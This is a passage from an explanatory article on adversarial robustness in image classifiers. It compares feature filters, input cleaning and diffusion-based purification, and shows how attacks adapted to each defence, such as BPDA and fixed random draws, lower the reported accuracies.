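| Qin and colleagues' method | 72.7% | 47.0% | 51.2% | 6.1% |

At 16/255, the denoising network's accuracy was 7.5%, compared with 42.6% against 2,000 targeted steps. It classified 12 more images out of 1,000 correctly than the network without denoising blocks, but 8 fewer at 4/255. Neither difference is large enough to show that the blocks help or harm.

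At 4/255, the new method improved accuracy under attack by about 7 points without any filtering. It penalises the difference between the loss near each training image and its linear approximation, so that the loss changes more predictably around the image. Qin and colleagues also noticed that images perturbed by 16/255 seemed to contain parts of objects from other classes, and suggested that perturbations this large shouldn't count as imperceptible. A filter designed to remove speckle is unlikely to remove parts of objects.

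More recent progress has come mostly from larger networks and more training images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) cites large transformers and convolutional networks on ImageNet, and 50 million additional images on CIFAR-10. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, was an adversarially trained WideResNet, a residual network with more channels per layer. It had no added feature filter, was trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, and kept 73.71% accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

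### Later filters inside the network

The second entry on the same leaderboard is the same network with a filter added after training. The filter, MeanSparse, reduces small variations of each feature around its average, which is meant to remove much of a perturbation but little of an ordinary image. RobustBench tests each network with AutoAttack, then lists a lower robust accuracy if a better attack produces one. Similar pairs appear further down the CIFAR-10 list and on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list.

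| Network | Without the filter | With the filter, AutoAttack | With the filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the filter seemed to help until the attack was adapted to it, and then accuracy fell below that of the unfiltered network. A filter that flattens small variations also makes the gradient zero for the flattened activations, because a tiny change to them has no effect on the output. The gradient then can't be used to find larger changes that would pass through the filter. The adapted attack runs the real filter forwards but replaces it with a smoother function when computing gradients. Researchers call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

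Suresh and colleagues put their filter at the very start of the network and avoided adversarial training. In their ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, the first layer has 256 filters of 15 by 15 pixels in place of the usual 16 filters of 3 by 3. Max pooling over 5 by 5 windows follows, with a stride of 1. With a budget of 1/255, the results were:

| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack |
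|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary first layer | 91.3% | 42.9% | 27.0% | 12.4% |
| New first layer | 83.1% | 59.6% | 60.0% | 55.1% |

The new layer made the network much harder to fool but lowered its ordinary accuracy by about 8 points. The perturbation budget, however, was only an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10. Unusually, 40 steps of PGD did no more damage than the single step of FGSM. The loss may be almost linear over such a small budget, in which case one step is enough, or the gradients may be misleading. AutoAttack, which includes a search without gradients, found more errors than either.

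On ImageNet, the new layer did not make the network robust without adversarial training. A ResNet-50 with both the layer and adversarial training kept 53.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 24.3% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from another study. The two networks may differ in their training as well as in their first layer, so the comparison can't isolate the filter's effect.

### Cleaning the image before classifying it

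Other defences leave the classifier unchanged and clean the image first, for example with JPEG compression or blurring. They often work well in grey-box tests, where the attacker knows the classifier but not the defence and so computes the attack on the classifier alone.

An attacker who knows about the cleaning step can include it in the calculation. If the step is a linear filter K, the classifier receives K(x + δ), and the input gradient becomes Kᵀg, where g is the gradient at the filtered image. The resulting perturbation has little of what the filter would remove, so a blurring filter shifts it to low frequencies. It need not be much larger as a result, since Guo and colleagues' low-frequency perturbations were only moderately longer than unrestricted ones. For steps that have no useful gradient, such as JPEG compression, the attacker can use an approximation, as with MeanSparse. For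 random steps, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences on web-shop pages shown to AI agents. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker did not know the defence and 8.3% when the attack took it into account. With added Gaussian noise, the corresponding figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. Similar failures have occurred for many years. *Keep It Real* (2025) notes that defences often look stronger than they are when nobody has tested them with attacks designed against them.

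### Purification with diffusion models

The most elaborate cleaning methods use diffusion models, which generate pictures by starting from noise and removing a little of it at a time. To purify a photograph x, the defence first adds noise:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · n

where n is Gaussian noise and ᾱₜ falls from near 1 towards 0 as the number of steps t grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and it should remove the perturbation along with it. DiffPure, introduced by Nie and colleagues in 2022, is the best-known version.

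Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MANI-Pure*, adapt the noise to the image's spectrum. They argue that perturbations are concentrated at high frequencies, where photographs are faint, although earlier results show that this depends on the dataset and the network. Their method divides the spectrum into bands, measures the average strength Mᵢ of the image in each band i, and gives the band a weight of

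wᵢ = 1 / (Mᵢ^γ + ε₀)

where ε₀ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With γ = 1.8, a band with a tenth of the strength gets about 63 times the weight.

The method then converts the weights into a map of pixel positions and multiplies ordinary Gaussian noise by this map, pixel by pixel. According to the published formula, this can put more noise in some parts of the image than in others, but it can't direct the noise to particular frequencies. If the map has the value W(p) at pixel p, the resulting noise has an average power of Σ W(p)² at every frequency.

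During noise removal, a second component called FreqPure keeps the strength of the perturbed image's low frequencies and stops their positions from shifting far. The high frequencies come from the diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, with CLIP as the classifier, each component had the following effect:

| Components | Unaltered images | PGD, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 86.5% | 85.6% |
| Weighted noise only | 87.3% | 86.3% |
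| FreqPure only | 91.8% | 90.2% |
| Both | 94.1% | 91.0% |

Most of the gain comes from preserving the low frequencies, which also raises accuracy on unaltered images. The weighted noise adds less than one percentage point under attack. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, the overall amount of noise mattered, but adapting the noise to the input made no clear difference. One purifier reached 87.5% accuracy under attack when it estimated where to put the noise and 84.2% when it did not, a difference within the margin of error for 60 test cases.

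The 91.0% also depends heavily on the classifier. With WideResNet-28-10 and the same purifier, accuracy was 92.6% on unaltered images, but only 61.3% under PGD and 78.7% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack usually lowers accuracy more than a 10-step PGD attack does, so the higher accuracy here suggests that it did not find the best perturbations. With CLIP, the most damaging attack in the comparison was BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 88.7% even though it only approximates the gradient.

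Huang and colleagues tested their method on 512 CIFAR-10 images, using 10 PGD steps, and averaged each gradient over 10 random draws. They report first place on RobustBench, but the April 2026 leaderboard does not list their method. According to a copy of RobustBench's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the leaderboard is meant for defences without randomness, because random defences often only make gradient attacks harder.

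### Re-evaluations of purification

Computing a gradient through dozens of noise-removal steps takes a lot of memory, so early evaluations used approximate gradients. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned whether the attacks in those evaluations were strong enough, and *ADBM* (2024) found that even the improved attacks that followed were insufficient.

Better attacks have lowered the figures. Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) measured 55.96%, and reduced the accuracy of another purifier, GDMP, from 90.10% to 40.97%. Two other groups reported about 46% for DiffPure.

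Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, asked how much of the remaining robustness comes from randomness. A purifier normally draws new random noise each time, so the attacker computes a perturbation for one set of draws and the defence uses another. Perturbations computed for different draws had a correlation of only 0.08. Even a perturbation computed from gradients averaged over many draws had a correlation of 0.17 with the best perturbation for a particular draw.

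They therefore used the same random draws for the attack and the test. Accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet at 4/255. These drops show that most of the measured robustness came from hiding the right direction from the attacker, not from removing the perturbation. They do not predict how often a real attack would succeed, because a real attacker could not know the draws in advance.

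### Filters that help without removing noise

Liu and Wei found that purification moves a perturbed image further from the original photograph, which is evidence that it does not work by removing the perturbation. With the standard diffusion method on CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance from the original grew from 1.08 to 3.64, and a measure of visual similarity fell from 0.965 to 0.796. The distance also grew when the perturbation was random noise instead of an attack.

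With the random draws fixed, purification mainly made nearby images more alike. If a change η to the image becomes a change η′ in the purified image, the ratio ‖η′‖/‖η‖ measures how much of the change remains. Liu and Wei measured this ratio for random changes and compared it with accuracy under attack.

| Noising steps | Share of a random change that remains | Accuracy under attack, draws fixed |
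|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.42 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 0.30 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.20 | 35.3% |

The purified images cluster around a point some distance from the original photograph. As the cluster shrinks, an attacker is less likely to push an image across a boundary between labels. This holds whether the perturbation is random, a useful pattern or a product of overlapping features.

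A defence can also work by adding fine detail, at least when the attacker does not expect it. Mustafa and colleagues cleaned images with a network that increases their resolution, after an optional step to remove noise. In grey-box tests, increasing the resolution alone restored correct labels, even though it added high frequencies to images that already had too many. They suggest that the new detail disrupts the perturbation's pattern and brings the image closer to natural ones.

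A filter can also defeat an attack by removing information about the object. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with one low-frequency and one high-frequency direction, filtering out the high frequency would make the classifier much harder to fool but less accurate, because the high-frequency direction used by the attack also reflects a real difference between the classes.

Xie and colleagues trained the denoising blocks together with the rest of the network, so the other layers could have learned different features because the filters were there. Those features might be harder to attack even if the filters removed little noise. Comparing the feature maps before and after a filter doesn't settle whether this happened, because a useful pattern can also look like speckle.

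A better test would repeat Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment using only the part of each perturbation that a filter removes. If the newly trained network still learned to recognise ordinary images, the filter would be removing useful patterns. If it learned nothing, that would be better evidence that the removed part is noise than any gain in accuracy under attack.
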